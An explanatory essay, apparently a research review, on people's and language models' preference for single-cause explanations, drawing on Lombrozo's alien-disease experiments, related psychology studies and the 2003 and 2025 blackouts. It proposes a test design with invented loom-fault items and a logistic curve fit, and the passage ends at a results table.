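# Do language models favour simple explanations of complex events, and how should that tendency be measured?

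## What makes an explanation simple, and when preferring it is a mistake

A simplicity preference is a tendency to choose or give the explanation with fewer causes, whether or not the evidence supports it. Psychologists have studied this tendency in people since at least the 1990s, often by asking participants to diagnose patients with invented diseases. It is now worth studying in language models too, because people ask them why a war began, why prices rose or why the power failed. The tendency matters most for contested events, where informed people disagree, given the available evidence, about the causes or their relative weight.

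On 14 August 2003, a blackout spread from Ohio across parts of the north-eastern United States and Ontario. A short explanation is that a utility called FirstEnergy let trees grow too close to its power lines, the lines touched them and failed, and the grid went down. *August 14th Blackout*, the official report by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, gives four groups of causes. FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council did not understand how vulnerable the Cleveland-Akron area was to voltage problems. FirstEnergy did not recognise that its system was deteriorating that afternoon. It also failed to manage the trees. The organisations that oversee the interconnected grid gave no effective diagnostic help in real time.

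Nothing in the short account is false. The task force itself concluded that poor tree management was the common cause of the failure of three 345-kilovolt lines and a smaller one. The account would be wrong if the person giving it meant that the other three groups of causes played no part. It would be badly reasoned if the evidence pointed to all four groups and the person considered only the trees. Even someone who knew the whole story could mislead by citing the trees with more certainty than the evidence allows, or by citing only the trees to a listener who wanted to know what to fix.

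The usual defence of the short account is Ockham's razor, the principle that one should not posit more things than necessary. In *Ockham's Razor*, Sober (2026) distinguishes a "razor of silence", where one leaves out the extra cause and takes no position on it, from a "razor of denial", where one asserts that the extra cause was absent. "The trees did it" could be read either way, and the two readings need very different support.

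### Two ways to count causes

People measure the simplicity of an explanation in different ways. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, distinguish parsimony, the number of elements an explanation requires, from concision, which can be measured by the number of words needed to communicate it. A 400-word answer that rests on one cause can therefore be more parsimonious than a ten-word sentence that names three. The discussion below is about the number of causes.

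The causes in an explanation can be counted in two ways. An explanation has greater node simplicity when it mentions fewer causes in total, and greater root simplicity when it leaves fewer causes unexplained. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (Pacer and Lombrozo, 2017) illustrates the difference with a patient called Billy, who is tired and losing weight. Insomnia would explain the tiredness, and a loss of appetite would explain the weight loss. Adding depression, which can cause both insomnia and appetite loss, raises the total number of causes from two to three but reduces the number left unexplained from two to one.

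```
              ┌─> insomnia ──────────> fatigue
depression ───┤
              └─> loss of appetite ──> weight loss
```

| Explanation | Causes it mentions (nodes) | Causes it leaves unexplained (roots) |
|---|---|---|
| Billy has depression, which brought on insomnia and a loss of appetite | 3 | 1 |
| Billy has no depression; insomnia and a loss of appetite arose separately | 2 | 2 |

Counting nodes favours the account without depression, while counting roots favours the account with it. Sometimes only one count changes. If heart disease explains a heart attack, adding that metabolic syndrome led to the heart disease raises the node count from one to two but leaves the root count at one. When Pacer and Lombrozo asked people to choose between explanations with structures like these, using invented diseases, people favoured fewer roots rather than fewer nodes.

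The difference appears in real disputes. The advocacy group Public Citizen, in *Report Fails to Identify Real Cause of 2003 Blackout*, argued that the task force had missed the real cause, electricity deregulation, and that staff cutbacks were behind FirstEnergy's failure to trim its trees. Suppose deregulation did produce all four of the official causes. The explanation would then mention at least five causes and leave only one unexplained. An evaluator who counted causes would score it as more complex than the official account, though many readers would find it simpler because one cause accounts for all the others.

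That feeling is no evidence that the claim is true. Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out that conspiracy theories also connect every visible fact to every other, but only by assuming an elaborate set of hidden connections.

Both counts also depend on how finely one divides things up. The task force's four groups contain thirteen lettered failures, plus the trees, so counting "four causes" already involves choosing a level of detail. Anyone who compares two explanations by number has to use the same level of detail for both.

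### When one cause is more probable than two

There is a good probabilistic case for the razor, and three terms are enough to state it. The prior odds are how likely one explanation is relative to another before anyone examines the case at hand. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if a given explanation were true. The posterior odds are how the explanations compare once the evidence is in. Bayes' theorem connects them:

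posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood under explanation 1 ÷ likelihood under explanation 2)

Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, use made-up numbers to compare two explanations of an aeroplane crash. Either the landing system failed, or the wings and the engine both did. Each kind of failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000. If wing and engine failures are independent, the chance of both is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The prior odds therefore favour the landing system by 1,000 to 1. If either explanation would have made a crash certain, the likelihoods are equal and the posterior odds are still 1,000 to 1, so preferring the single cause is correct in this case.

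Suppose someone also saw black smoke coming from the engine before the crash. An engine failure would explain the smoke, but a landing system failure hardly would. If the crash and the smoke together have a probability of 1 in 10,000 when only the landing system failed, and are certain when the wings and engine failed, the posterior odds in favour of the landing system explanation become 1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1/10. The two-cause explanation is now ten times as probable as the single-cause one, although its prior probability was a thousand times lower.

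Evidence can make the longer explanation more probable than the shorter one. The longer explanation can also be more probable, or nearly as probable, before any evidence is considered. The shorter explanation's 1,000 to 1 advantage assumes that the causes are independent and have similar prior probabilities, as Johnson and colleagues state, and either assumption can be false.

Suppose wing faults and engine faults were common, each with a probability of 1 in 20, and still independent. Both would then occur together 1 time in 400. Before anyone had looked at the wreckage, that combination would be two and a half times as probable as a landing-system failure at 1 in 1,000.

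Now suppose each failure again has a probability of 1 in 1,000, but a failing wing also knocks out the engine half the time. The chance of both is then roughly 1/1,000 × 1/2, or 1 in 2,000. Multiplying the two separate probabilities would wrongly give 1 in 1,000,000. The single cause's advantage shrinks from 1,000:1 to about 2:1.

This second kind of case is common in power grids. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force warned that several failures in one area are "likely to be interdependent rather than random". If three lines each failed independently on one afternoon in a thousand, all three would fail together on one afternoon in a billion. Neglected trees along all three lines would make a joint failure far less surprising. This supports a shared cause, and so one sort of simplicity, but it is also a reason not to dismiss an account merely because it lists three failures. Sober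 makes the general point that inferring a common cause from correlated events, where it is plausible, usually depends on empirical assumptions about the case. Occam's razor provides no separate justification. Huemer reached a related conclusion about philosophy in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?* (2009). He reviewed four accounts of why parsimony is a virtue in empirical theories and found that none extends naturally to the philosophical arguments he examined.

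Likelihoods provide another argument for the razor. An explanation that could fit almost any outcome has to divide its probability among all of them. Suppose one explanation gave a 90% chance to what happened, while a more flexible rival gave 10% to each of ten outcomes, including this one. The observation favours the first explanation by nine to one. Statisticians call this the Bayesian Occam's razor, and *Bayesian Occam's Razor Is a Razor of the People* describes two experiments in which people's intuitive judgments followed it. But it penalises flexibility, which is different from having many causes. "Greed at the utility" is a single cause that would fit nearly any blackout, while the task force's four groups contain quite specific claims that an investigator could check.

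Probability also shows why staying silent about a cause and denying it need different support. "Trees" can never be less probable than "trees and unaware operators", because every case of the longer description is also a case of the shorter one. This is true whatever the facts are, so it isn't evidence about whether the operators were aware. But if operators were unaware in 90% of blackouts that resembled this one, "trees and unaware operators" would be nine times as probable as "trees and alert operators", and anyone asserting the latter would need strong evidence to overturn those odds.

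A simplicity bias is a preference for simplicity stronger than the probabilities justify. For example, choosing a single-cause explanation shows bias if the odds are 10 to 1 against it, but not if they are 1,000 to 1 in its favour. Without at least a rough estimate of the odds, an observer who sees a person or a model give the simpler explanation can report only a preference, not a bias.

### Finding the causes and choosing which to mention

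So far the problem has been to work out which causes were present, but much everyday explaining starts once the causes are known. Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Plural Causes*, give the example of a forest fire after a lightning strike. People say that the lightning caused the fire and leave out the oxygen in the air, although they know the fire needed both. Konuk and colleagues call this causal selection, which means choosing which of several known causes to mention as the important ones. They distinguish it from causal inference, which means learning the causal facts in the first place. When an outcome needs every one of several causes, people tend to select the least expected, which is why they mention the lightning and not the oxygen. When any one of the causes would have been enough, they tend to select the most normal.

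The odds in the previous section don't measure whether a selection is good, because that depends on what the listener needs. The North American Electric Reliability Council, the industry body that set the grid's standards in 2003, wrote in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose". Its investigators accepted that a tree had touched a line, but they wanted causes that somebody could correct, such as a badly run vegetation programme.

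The four-cause account is also selective. The task force linked the word "cause" to the organisations responsible for anticipating trouble, so it listed poor management of reactive power, the component of electrical power that supports voltage, rather than a shortage of it. An engineer with a different purpose could reasonably have included the shortage.

A more recent blackout, which hit continental Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, prompted both good and bad one-cause explanations. The Citizen, in *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026), reported that the outage had raised doubts about Spain's heavy dependence on renewable energy. Other commentators blamed a lack of inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators. In March 2026, the association of European grid operators published a 49-member expert panel's finding that the blackout resulted from many interacting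 factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and the rapid disconnection of generators (ENTSO-E, 2026).

*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (UK Energy Research Centre, 2026) rejected both one-cause explanations. It quoted the panel's finding that even much higher inertia would not have prevented the loss of synchronism, but it also quoted the panel's description of ineffective voltage control as the "key phenomenon". ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, also said the problem was voltage control rather than renewables (PV Tech, *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*, 2026).

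"Too little inertia" and "voltage control failed" are equally short, but the inertia answer is a poor inference because the evidence counts against it. The voltage answer is a fair selection when given by people who have the full list of contributing factors. It would be a poor inference from someone who had concluded that nothing else contributed, or who had been asked to identify every factor.

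They also cover a good deal of ground. The diagram of causes in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a press briefing, has four separate boxes for gaps in voltage control:

- a narrow margin between the permitted voltage and the level at which equipment disconnects
- conventional generators whose voltage support was not effective
- renewable generators that did not respond to voltage changes
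- voltage-lowering devices that operators had to switch by hand

One of the four is about renewable generators, though someone told that renewables were not the problem would be unlikely to guess that. The UK Energy Research Centre explains that these generators could have helped control voltage, but Spanish rules did not require them to.

### Four behaviours, and what each test needs

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using probabilities it learned from very large collections of writing. Drawing each token from those probabilities is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely tokens. Because of sampling, the same question can yield one cause on one run and three on the next. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of a model's tendency, and an evaluator has to ask the question repeatedly.

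Preference tuning is a later stage of training in which developers adjust a model towards answers that human raters, or another model used in their place, preferred. If raters like tidy explanations, tuning could push a model towards giving fewer causes. This hypothesis needs testing because the method doesn't guarantee that effect.

The word "simplicity" can also mislead because it has more than one meaning. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), an analysis of how language models determine causal structure in text, argues that neural networks have architectural features that force simplicity in modelling. This is simplicity in what the network learns about its data, and a network could have it and still write explanations with seven causes.

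"The model prefers simple explanations" can describe at least four different behaviours.

| Behaviour | Example from the 2003 blackout | What a test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the explanation with fewer causes | Picking "trees" when the options are "trees" and "trees and unaware operators" | Fixed options and known odds between them |
| Constructing an explanation with fewer causes | Working through the grid's records and finding only the tree contacts | A case whose true causes the evaluator knows |
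| Mentioning fewer causes in prose | Writing a paragraph about trees with all four groups of causes to hand | A reference list of the causes that expert sources give, compiled before anyone reads the model's answer |
| Stating one cause with too much confidence | Writing flatly that trees caused the blackout when the evidence is thin or disputed | Separate measures of how firm the wording is and how strong the evidence is |

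A result on one row does not carry over to another. A model might accept a two-cause explanation whenever a choice task offers one, yet never propose one in a construction task, where it has to come up with the second cause itself. The wording of a choice task also matters, because asking for the "best" explanation doesn't specify whether the model should pick the most probable or the most satisfying one. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, asked some people how probable each explanation was and others how satisfying it was. Simpler explanations scored higher on both, but the researchers concluded that simplicity also makes explanations satisfying for reasons unrelated to probability.

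The number of causes a model names in prose is harder to interpret, because a user who asks for one sentence will probably get one cause, and that may be a good selection. A follow-up question, such as what else contributed, helps distinguish a model that left out other causes from one that could not name them. The test is imperfect because the question encourages the model to add causes whether or not they contributed.

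Confidence needs its own measurement because it can vary while the number of causes stays fixed. A hedge is wording that marks a claim as uncertain or disputed, such as "probably" or "investigators disagree about". Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often claims made with that confidence are true. Of a hundred claims that a well-calibrated model makes with 70% confidence, about seventy should be true. A model can name a single cause and hedge it properly. It can also list all four groups of causes of the 2003 blackout and then claim, without support, that the trees accounted for most of it, an error that counting causes would not detect.

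## Testing the choice between one cause and two when the odds are known

A choice task is easy to score because the evaluator writes the competing explanations and sets the odds between them. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) gave university students a version of this task that later researchers have often reused.

The students imagined they were doctors on Zorg, a planet with 750 aliens. One alien, Treda, has sore minttels (an invented body part) and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease always causes the soreness but never the spots, and a Humel infection always causes the spots but never the soreness. Nothing else causes either symptom. The students then chose the "most satisfying" explanation from six options, which were the three diseases alone and the three possible pairs. Because the diseases were invented,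 the students could not use medical knowledge to choose.

In the first experiment, one group was not told how common the diseases were, and 96% of them chose the single disease, Tritchet's syndrome. This shows a simplicity preference but doesn't establish a simplicity bias, because one disease is more probable than two if all three are similarly rare. Of the students who chose the single disease, 39% said that it seemed more likely.

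An earlier study, by the psychologists Read and Marcus-Newhall in 1993, had the same weakness. It described a woman who was tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. People preferred to explain her symptoms by pregnancy rather than by a combination of mononucleosis, a lapse in exercise and a virus. Lombrozo points out that people could have preferred pregnancy only because it was more probable.

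### Adding the odds

Lombrozo's second experiment therefore gave 144 new participants the number of aliens with each disease. The disease that caused both symptoms always affected 50 of the 750. The other two each affected from 50 to 620, so the odds ran from 15:1 in favour of one disease to 10:1 against it. Each participant saw only one of eight sets of numbers.

In one condition, 50 aliens had Tritchet's syndrome, 225 had Morad's disease and 210 had a Humel infection. If Morad's and Humel are independent, the calculation is:

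- one disease: 50/750 = 0.067
- two diseases: 225/750 × 210/750 = 0.30 × 0.28 = 0.084

That makes 50 aliens with the single disease against 63 with two diseases, or odds of about 4:5. If people chose each explanation in proportion to its probability, 4 in 9, or 44%, would choose the single disease.

Lombrozo's participants chose the single disease much more often than matching would predict. Across all eight conditions, 71% chose it. The share fell as the odds turned against the single disease, but over a third still chose it at 1:10. Lombrozo fitted a curve to the results and found that the group behaved as if it had multiplied the odds for the single disease by about 4 (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). In Bayesian terms, the participants started with prior odds of 4:1 for the simpler explanation and then took reasonable account of the numbers. In the worked condition, multiplying 4:5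 by 4 gives 16:5, so about 76% should choose the single disease.

The table compares these predictions with results from the second experiment and from a third, which used four of the same odds levels.

| Odds, one disease : two | Choosing one disease if choices match the odds | The same, with the odds multiplied by 4 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:1 | 94% | 98% | 94% | 96% |
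| 9:10 | 47% | 78% | 89% | 59% |
| 2:3 | 40% | 73% | 61% | not run |
| 1:2 | 33% | 67% | 67% | 56% |
| 1:10 | 9% | 29% | 39% | 41% |

The factor of 4 is a rough summary. Only 18 people saw each set of numbers in the second experiment, so the 39% at 1:10 represents seven people.

The factor also depends on treating probability matching as the unbiased response. Pacer and Lombrozo note that matching is common in human judgment, but a participant who only wanted to be right as often as possible would choose two diseases whenever the odds favoured them, even at 9:10.

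Participants' trouble with the arithmetic doesn't explain much of the result. On the next page of the questionnaire, 69% of them solved a problem that required the same kind of multiplication, and they were hardly more likely than the rest to have chosen two diseases. Misreading explains a little of the result. Seventeen people may have thought that a disease that "never causes" spots would also stop another disease from causing them. Without those people, the fitted factor falls from about 3.7 (which Lombrozo rounds to 4) to about 3.2.

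### Memory and explicit probabilities

In the third experiment, 108 people learned how common the diseases were by watching test results for 75 aliens per disease appear on a screen, a few aliens at a time and without totals. They chose an explanation and then estimated what percentage of the population had each disease. The preference was somewhat weaker than before, equivalent to prior odds of roughly 2:1.

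The estimates were accurate on average, but people who had chosen the single disease against the odds overestimated its frequency, which was just under 7%. At odds of 1:2, their estimates averaged 19%, compared with 8% among people who had chosen two diseases. At 1:10, the averages were 29% and 10%, though that difference was not statistically significant on its own. The two groups' estimates for the other diseases did not differ reliably.

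Lombrozo thought it unlikely that these people had misjudged the frequency first and then chosen accordingly, because the overestimates appeared only where the simple explanation was improbable. Pacer and Lombrozo later varied whether people explained before or after estimating, and concluded that committing to a simple but less likely explanation distorts people's memory of what they have seen.

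The fourth experiment used odds of 2:3 and changed one thing at a time. One group also learned how many aliens had each pair of diseases, including 73 with the two that together explained Treda's symptoms. They could compare this with the 50 who had the single disease without multiplying anything, and only 17% chose the single disease. Another group did not get the pair counts but had to choose the "most likely" explanation rather than the most satisfying one, and 46% chose the single disease. In the second experiment, 61% chose it at the same odds, but with so few participants the difference could easily be due to chance.

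So stating the probability largely removed the preference, while changing the wording had no clear effect. This suggests that people use simplicity partly as a substitute for probabilities they don't know. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo found further evidence in two 2022 studies of 233 people each. When participants had to estimate the priors and likelihoods themselves, they rated the one-disease explanation about 27 points higher on a 100-point scale than those estimates could account for, whether they were rating probability or satisfaction. When the researchers supplied the numbers, the gap fell to 13 points for probability but only to 24 for satisfaction.

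A model evaluator therefore has good reason to ask for both satisfaction and probability ratings. If a model favours the simpler explanation only in its satisfaction ratings, that may be a matter of taste, but favouring it in the probability ratings is an error.

### The causes that an explanation leaves out

"Treda has Tritchet's syndrome", like "the trees did it", could stay silent about the other causes or deny them. Lombrozo calculated the odds on the silent reading, which she considered the natural one and which makes her estimate of the bias conservative. Denying the other diseases changes the odds considerably. In the worked condition, they become:

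- Tritchet's only: 0.067 × 0.70 × 0.72 = 0.034
- Morad's and Humel only: 0.30 × 0.28 × 0.93 = 0.078

If each option rules out the diseases it doesn't name, the odds are 3:7 rather than 4:5. In the most extreme condition they are about 1:290 rather than 1:10, because the other two diseases are so common there that an alien with neither is very rare. Anyone who read the options this way and still chose the single disease was making a much larger mistake than one would conclude from the published odds.

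Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, tested whether this kind of neglect helps produce the preference for simple explanations. They call an explanation "agnostic" if it leaves out the other possible causes and "atheist" if it says they are absent, terms they take from Sober. In their first study, 291 people read about things such as old museum clocks that ran slow and skipped hours. Misplaced spring-plugs caused both problems, while worn gears and a winding malfunction each caused one. The options stated which faults were present and which were absent.

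When each fault occurred in 20% of clocks, the single fault was four times as probable as the pair. When each occurred in 80%, the pair was four times as probable, because a clock with only one of three such common faults would be unusual. Participants who considered which faults were absent should therefore have favoured the single fault when faults were rare and the pair when they were common. On a scale from −5 to 5, where positive numbers indicate a preference for the single fault, the average rating fell only slightly, from 1.84 for rare faults to 1.13 for common ones.

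The researchers could classify the response patterns of 96 participants who rated the explanations after learning of the clock's problems. About 43% favoured the single cause in both conditions, as someone who ignored absences would, and only 14% switched as the probabilities required. Other habits, such as assuming that faults are always rare, could also lead people to favour the single cause in both conditions, so two further studies made the absences harder to ignore.

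In one scenario, a factory's store-room is missing exactly four ounces of oil. Machine A takes four ounces, and machines B and C take two each, so the answer depends on which machines nobody refilled. The unwarranted preference for simplicity shrank in scenarios like this, and also when the researchers described absences as causes with their own effects.

Neuroscience News covered this research in *Human Mind Prefers Simple Explanations Over Complex Truths* (2025), which reported that the paper, published in *Memory & Cognition*, had won an award from the Psychonomic Society. The news report describes people as neglecting "hidden" causes, which is broader than what the first study tested. Participants in that study knew about every possible cause and could see from the options which ones were absent.

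### Roots and efficiency

In Lombrozo's task no disease causes another, so node simplicity (fewer causes) and root simplicity (fewer unexplained causes) always favour the same explanation. Pacer and Lombrozo separated the two by adding a disease that could cause two others, and found that people favour fewer roots. In their first experiment, which gave no frequencies, 83% of participants chose the explanation that included this common cause, even though it mentioned three diseases rather than two. When the extra disease only lengthened a chain, leaving one unexplained cause either way, 44% chose to include it.

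People might have assumed that two diseases rarely occur together without a common cause, so the first result might have reflected a judgment about probability. A second experiment therefore showed each of 291 participants 120 aliens, each marked with every disease it had. Participants' choices closely followed the observed frequencies for the chain. For the common cause, they chose as if they had started with a probability of 0.69 in its favour, or prior odds of a little over 2:1. Their choices departed from the frequencies only when the frequencies did not already favour the common cause.

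An evaluator has to decide in advance whether a test measures a preference for fewer nodes (all the causes in an explanation) or fewer roots (the causes it leaves unexplained), because a model that preferred explanations with a common cause would often choose the longer one.

Psychologists have also asked why the preference exists. Claudia Sehl, Ori Friedman and Stephanie Denison ran seven experiments with 2,820 people, and Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions* reproduces their abstract. Participants learned of a simple and a complex way an outcome could come about. Some judged these as explanations of the outcome, and others as methods of producing it. In both kinds of judgment, people preferred the simple option when they had no statistics on how common or reliable the causes were, but the preference often shrank and reversed when they had statistics. In a passage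 quoted in Temple Law School's *BRAIN LESSONS*, the researchers suggest that both preferences reflect a liking for reaching goals efficiently. If the goal is to describe what caused something, naming fewer causes is more efficient.

The abstract of *Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* appears to contradict this, but it uses "efficiency" in a different sense. Sehl and her colleagues asked whether people like explanations that achieve a goal with few causes. The abstract reports two studies, with 766 people, of whether people use simplicity to save themselves effort. Participants relied on simplicity more when their goal was accuracy than when it was efficiency, and relying on it was associated with slower and more accurate judgments. Both findings could be true, and the second is also a reason not to treat every use of simplicity as laziness.

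### Turning the task into a test for a model

No run of this task on a language model turned up in a brief search, though one may well exist. The design below adapts the human experiments. An item might describe a mill with 1,000 looms:

> A cracked orvel always makes a loom hum and drop threads. A dry sollet always makes it hum but never makes it drop threads. A bent brinnet always makes it drop threads but never makes it hum. Nothing else causes either problem, and the three faults occur independently. About 10 looms have a cracked orvel, 200 have a dry sollet and 100 have a bent brinnet. One loom is humming and dropping threads.

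The model chooses between "a cracked orvel and neither of the other faults" and "a dry sollet and a bent brinnet, but no cracked orvel". Their probabilities are 0.01 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.0072 and 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.0198, so the odds of the single fault against the pair are 4:11. If the model's choices matched these odds, it would choose the single fault 27% of the time. If it multiplied the odds by 4, as Lombrozo's students did, it would choose the single fault 59% of the time.

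These options specify which faults are absent, so there is only one correct calculation. The faults are also fairly rare, which limits the error if the model ignores the absences. It would then use odds of 1:2 instead of 4:11, whereas in Lombrozo's most extreme condition the same mistake would give 1:10 instead of 1:290.

The evaluator should write many scenarios in different settings, with new names and counts. Each name should refer to the two-symptom fault in some versions and to a one-symptom fault in others. The order of the faults and of the options should also vary, because otherwise a model that tends to pick option A could appear to prefer simplicity.

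The odds should run well past even in both directions, perhaps from 20:1 to 1:100, because a strongly biased model might not switch by 1:10. Some items should also test whether a model compares raw counts instead of multiplying probabilities. Suppose 100 looms have the two-symptom fault and 200 have each of the other two faults. The two-symptom fault alone is still more probable than the other two together, by 16 to 9, so a model that chose the pair would be erring towards complexity.

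The model should be asked in separate runs for the "most satisfying" and the "most likely" explanation. A third version of the question should give the number of looms with each exact combination of faults, as the fourth alien experiment did for pairs of diseases. If a bias disappears in that version, the model was probably failing to work out or use the joint probability, but if it persists, the cause is something other than arithmetic.

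Each item needs a new conversation, because a model that saw ten versions in a row could work out what was being tested. In 1994 the psychologist David Lagnado showed 20 computer science graduate students the same problem at several different odds, and most of them followed the probabilities. Lombrozo suspects that seeing the odds change revealed the study's purpose to them.

Some runs should let the model reason in writing before it answers and others should require an immediate choice, with the results reported separately. A model that can multiply two fractions may get every "most likely" item right once it writes out the calculation. It is less clear whether it would do the calculation unprompted when asked which explanation is most satisfying. Most of Lombrozo's students could do the multiplication, but many of them still chose the less probable explanation.

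Researchers also need to check that the model understands the rules, for instance by asking in a separate conversation whether a loom with a dry sollet could also drop threads for some other reason. About half of the people Pacer and Lombrozo recruited failed their reading checks. A model that misreads the rules could produce a clear pattern of results that has nothing to do with a preference for simplicity.

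### Fitting the curve

Once the model has answered each item many times, the evaluator can fit a logistic curve, the same kind that Lombrozo used:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × ln(odds)

Here p is the share of answers that choose the single cause, "odds" means the true odds in its favour, and ln is the natural logarithm. The intercept, a, measures the lean towards the single cause at even odds, where ln(odds) is 0. An unbiased respondent has an intercept of 0. The slope, b, measures how strongly the choices respond to the odds, and it is 1 if the shares of answers match the probabilities.

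Lombrozo's second experiment gave an intercept of about 1.3 and a slope of about 0.8, though the slope was not reliably different from 1. The "factor of about 4" comes from the intercept, since e^1.3 is about 3.7. The group would split evenly at ln(odds) = −a ÷ b, or odds of about 1:5, so the pair of diseases had to be roughly five times as probable as the single one before half the group would choose it.

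For a model, the even-split point is usually the better number to compare, because the intercept changes with the sampling temperature. Suppose the model answers immediately with one of two letters, and its fit at temperature 1 happens to be the same as the students'. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds of every choice, so the intercept becomes 2.6 and the slope 1.6. Read as prior odds, the intercept has jumped from 3.7:1 to 13.5:1, although nothing about the model has changed except a setting. The even-split point is still about 1:5. (If the model writes out its reasoning first, temperature affects the reasoning too, and this tidy relationship no longer holds.)

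Some models will give the same answer every time at a given odds level. The curve then becomes a step, so the fitted slope is meaningless. Reporting the two odds levels between which the model switched answers is enough.

### Why a model's 39% is not a group's 39%

At odds of 1:10, 39% of Lombrozo's participants chose the single disease. Each participant answered only once, so we can't tell from the percentage whether seven of the eighteen would always have chosen it and the rest never, or whether all eighteen were undecided and might have answered differently on another day. The response patterns in the clock study suggest that people differ, since some consistently ignored the absences and a smaller number took them into account.

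When one model gives the single-cause answer in 39 of 100 samples, the variation comes from random draws within one system, and setting the temperature to zero would remove it. A smooth curve for a group of students can come from individuals who each switch abruptly at different odds, while a smooth curve for a model can come from one system gradually becoming less likely to choose the single cause. The slopes therefore measure different things, and matching percentages don't show that a model reasons like a typical person.

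Repeated samples also give a false sense of precision. A thousand answers about the looms would establish how the model responds to that item, but they would be weak evidence of how it responds to clocks or diseases, so the margin of error should reflect the number of scenarios. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo dealt with a similar problem in the clock study by using a statistical model that allowed for differences between scenarios as well as between participants. Someone testing language models could do the same, with models in place of participants, though five models from three companies are not a random sample of language models.

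### The published aliens

Treda, Zorg and Tritchet's syndrome are poor material for testing a language model because they appear in several papers available online. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research on explanation, also describes the experiments and their results. A model trained on such texts might recognise the puzzle and give the answer that the probabilities support, or it might repeat the answer that most people gave. Either way, the test would measure the model's memory.

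The original alien scenario is still useful as a comparison. If a model switches from one cause to two at odds of 1:5 on twenty new scenarios but at even odds on the Zorg version, it has probably seen that version before. Changing the names only partly prevents this, since a model could still recognise the structure of one cause that explains two effects, against two causes that explain one each. Changing the subject to looms or store-room oil helps. It also helps to include items where the single cause is the right answer, because a model that has learned to distrust simple explanations in such puzzles will get those items wrong.

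## When people prefer more causes

The students in Lombrozo's study explained the symptoms of an imaginary alien. In 2017 the psychologists Zemla, Sloman, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado instead asked people to rate explanations of real events, and people gave higher ratings to explanations with more causes.

One question in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (Lim and Oppenheimer, 2020) was why China's population was not falling after 35 years of the one-child policy. Answer A was that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural populations. Answer B was that people were living longer and that wealthier couples could pay the fine for breaking the rule. Answer AB was A followed by B.

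Ninety people each read one version of the answer to each of six questions like this and rated whether it was a good explanation. On every question, AB scored higher than the average of A and B, and 75 of the 90 people rated the AB answers they saw higher than the others. When Zemla and colleagues compared AB with the more popular of its two parts, AB scored clearly higher on three questions. Its advantage on a fourth narrowly missed statistical significance, and the differences on the other two could easily have been due to chance.

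Participants had expected several causes. Before reading each answer, they rated how many mechanisms a good answer should include, from 1 (only one) to 7 (many), and the average ratings ranged from 3.8 to 5.7. Most AB answers went beyond what participants had asked for, but none scored lower than either of its parts alone.

An earlier experiment by the same group used 24 explanations from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where users explain things in plain language. The researchers drew a diagram of the causes in each explanation and counted its roots. Among 235 people, explanations with more roots got higher ratings (a correlation of 0.64), while longer causal chains made no difference (0.08). Pacer and Lombrozo's participants favoured fewer roots, so the two results conflict even though both studies counted causes in the same way.

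### Prior probability and fit

In Lombrozo's task, each disease always produced its symptoms, so a second disease could not make the symptoms more likely. Real causes are less reliable, so a second cause can make an outcome more likely. Suppose the exemptions alone gave China's population a 50% chance of growing, and longer lives alone gave it a 60% chance. If the two worked independently, together they would give it an 80% chance (1 − 0.5 × 0.4).

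Zemla and colleagues suggest that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations* similarly suggests that people preferred to credit several factors jointly because the joint explanation was sufficient for the effect and the single factor was not. The Psychonomic Society commentary *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?* proposes that people may have learned that events of this sort often have several causes.

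The inevitability account is about the likelihood, or fit, while the commentary's is about the prior. Johnson and colleagues measured people's judgments of both, and propose that people use two opposing rules of thumb, taking fewer causes as a sign of a higher prior and more causes as a sign of a better fit.

The first study, with 71 people, used a version of Lombrozo's puzzle about elves: one infection could cause both symptoms, and two other diseases could cause one each. Some participants judged whether a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have only the infection or both of the other diseases. On a scale from −5 to 5, they favoured the single infection by 2.19 points. Other participants judged whether an elf with only the infection or an elf with both other diseases was more likely to develop both symptoms. They favoured the elf with two diseases by 1.41 points, though nothing in the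 story supported this preference. If each disease produced each of its symptoms 80% of the time, independently, either elf would develop both symptoms 64% of the time.

People still preferred a single cause when causes were unreliable, but less strongly. Sixty-six people judged Lombrozo's aliens and three similar cases. When diseases always caused their symptoms, participants favoured the single disease by 3.81 points. When diseases often but not always caused their symptoms, with the percentages set so that both explanations fitted equally well, participants favoured it by between 2.5 and 3 points.

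People's judgments also depended on the subject matter. Johnson and colleagues wrote items about physical systems such as ultraviolet waves, biological ones such as crops, artifacts such as clocks, and social ones such as volleyball teams. In the table, negative numbers mean that people's judgments favoured one cause, and positive numbers mean that they favoured two. The prior and fit columns come from one study of 174 people, and the last two columns come from another of 390.

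| System | Prior | Fit | Most likely explanation, causes always work | Most likely explanation, causes often work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | −1.11 | 0.10 | −2.76 | −2.15 |
| Biological | −0.90 | 0.29 | −2.59 | −2.15 |
| Artifact | −0.75 | 0.75 | −2.32 | −1.81 |
| Social | 0.08 | 1.00 | −1.81 | −1.22 |

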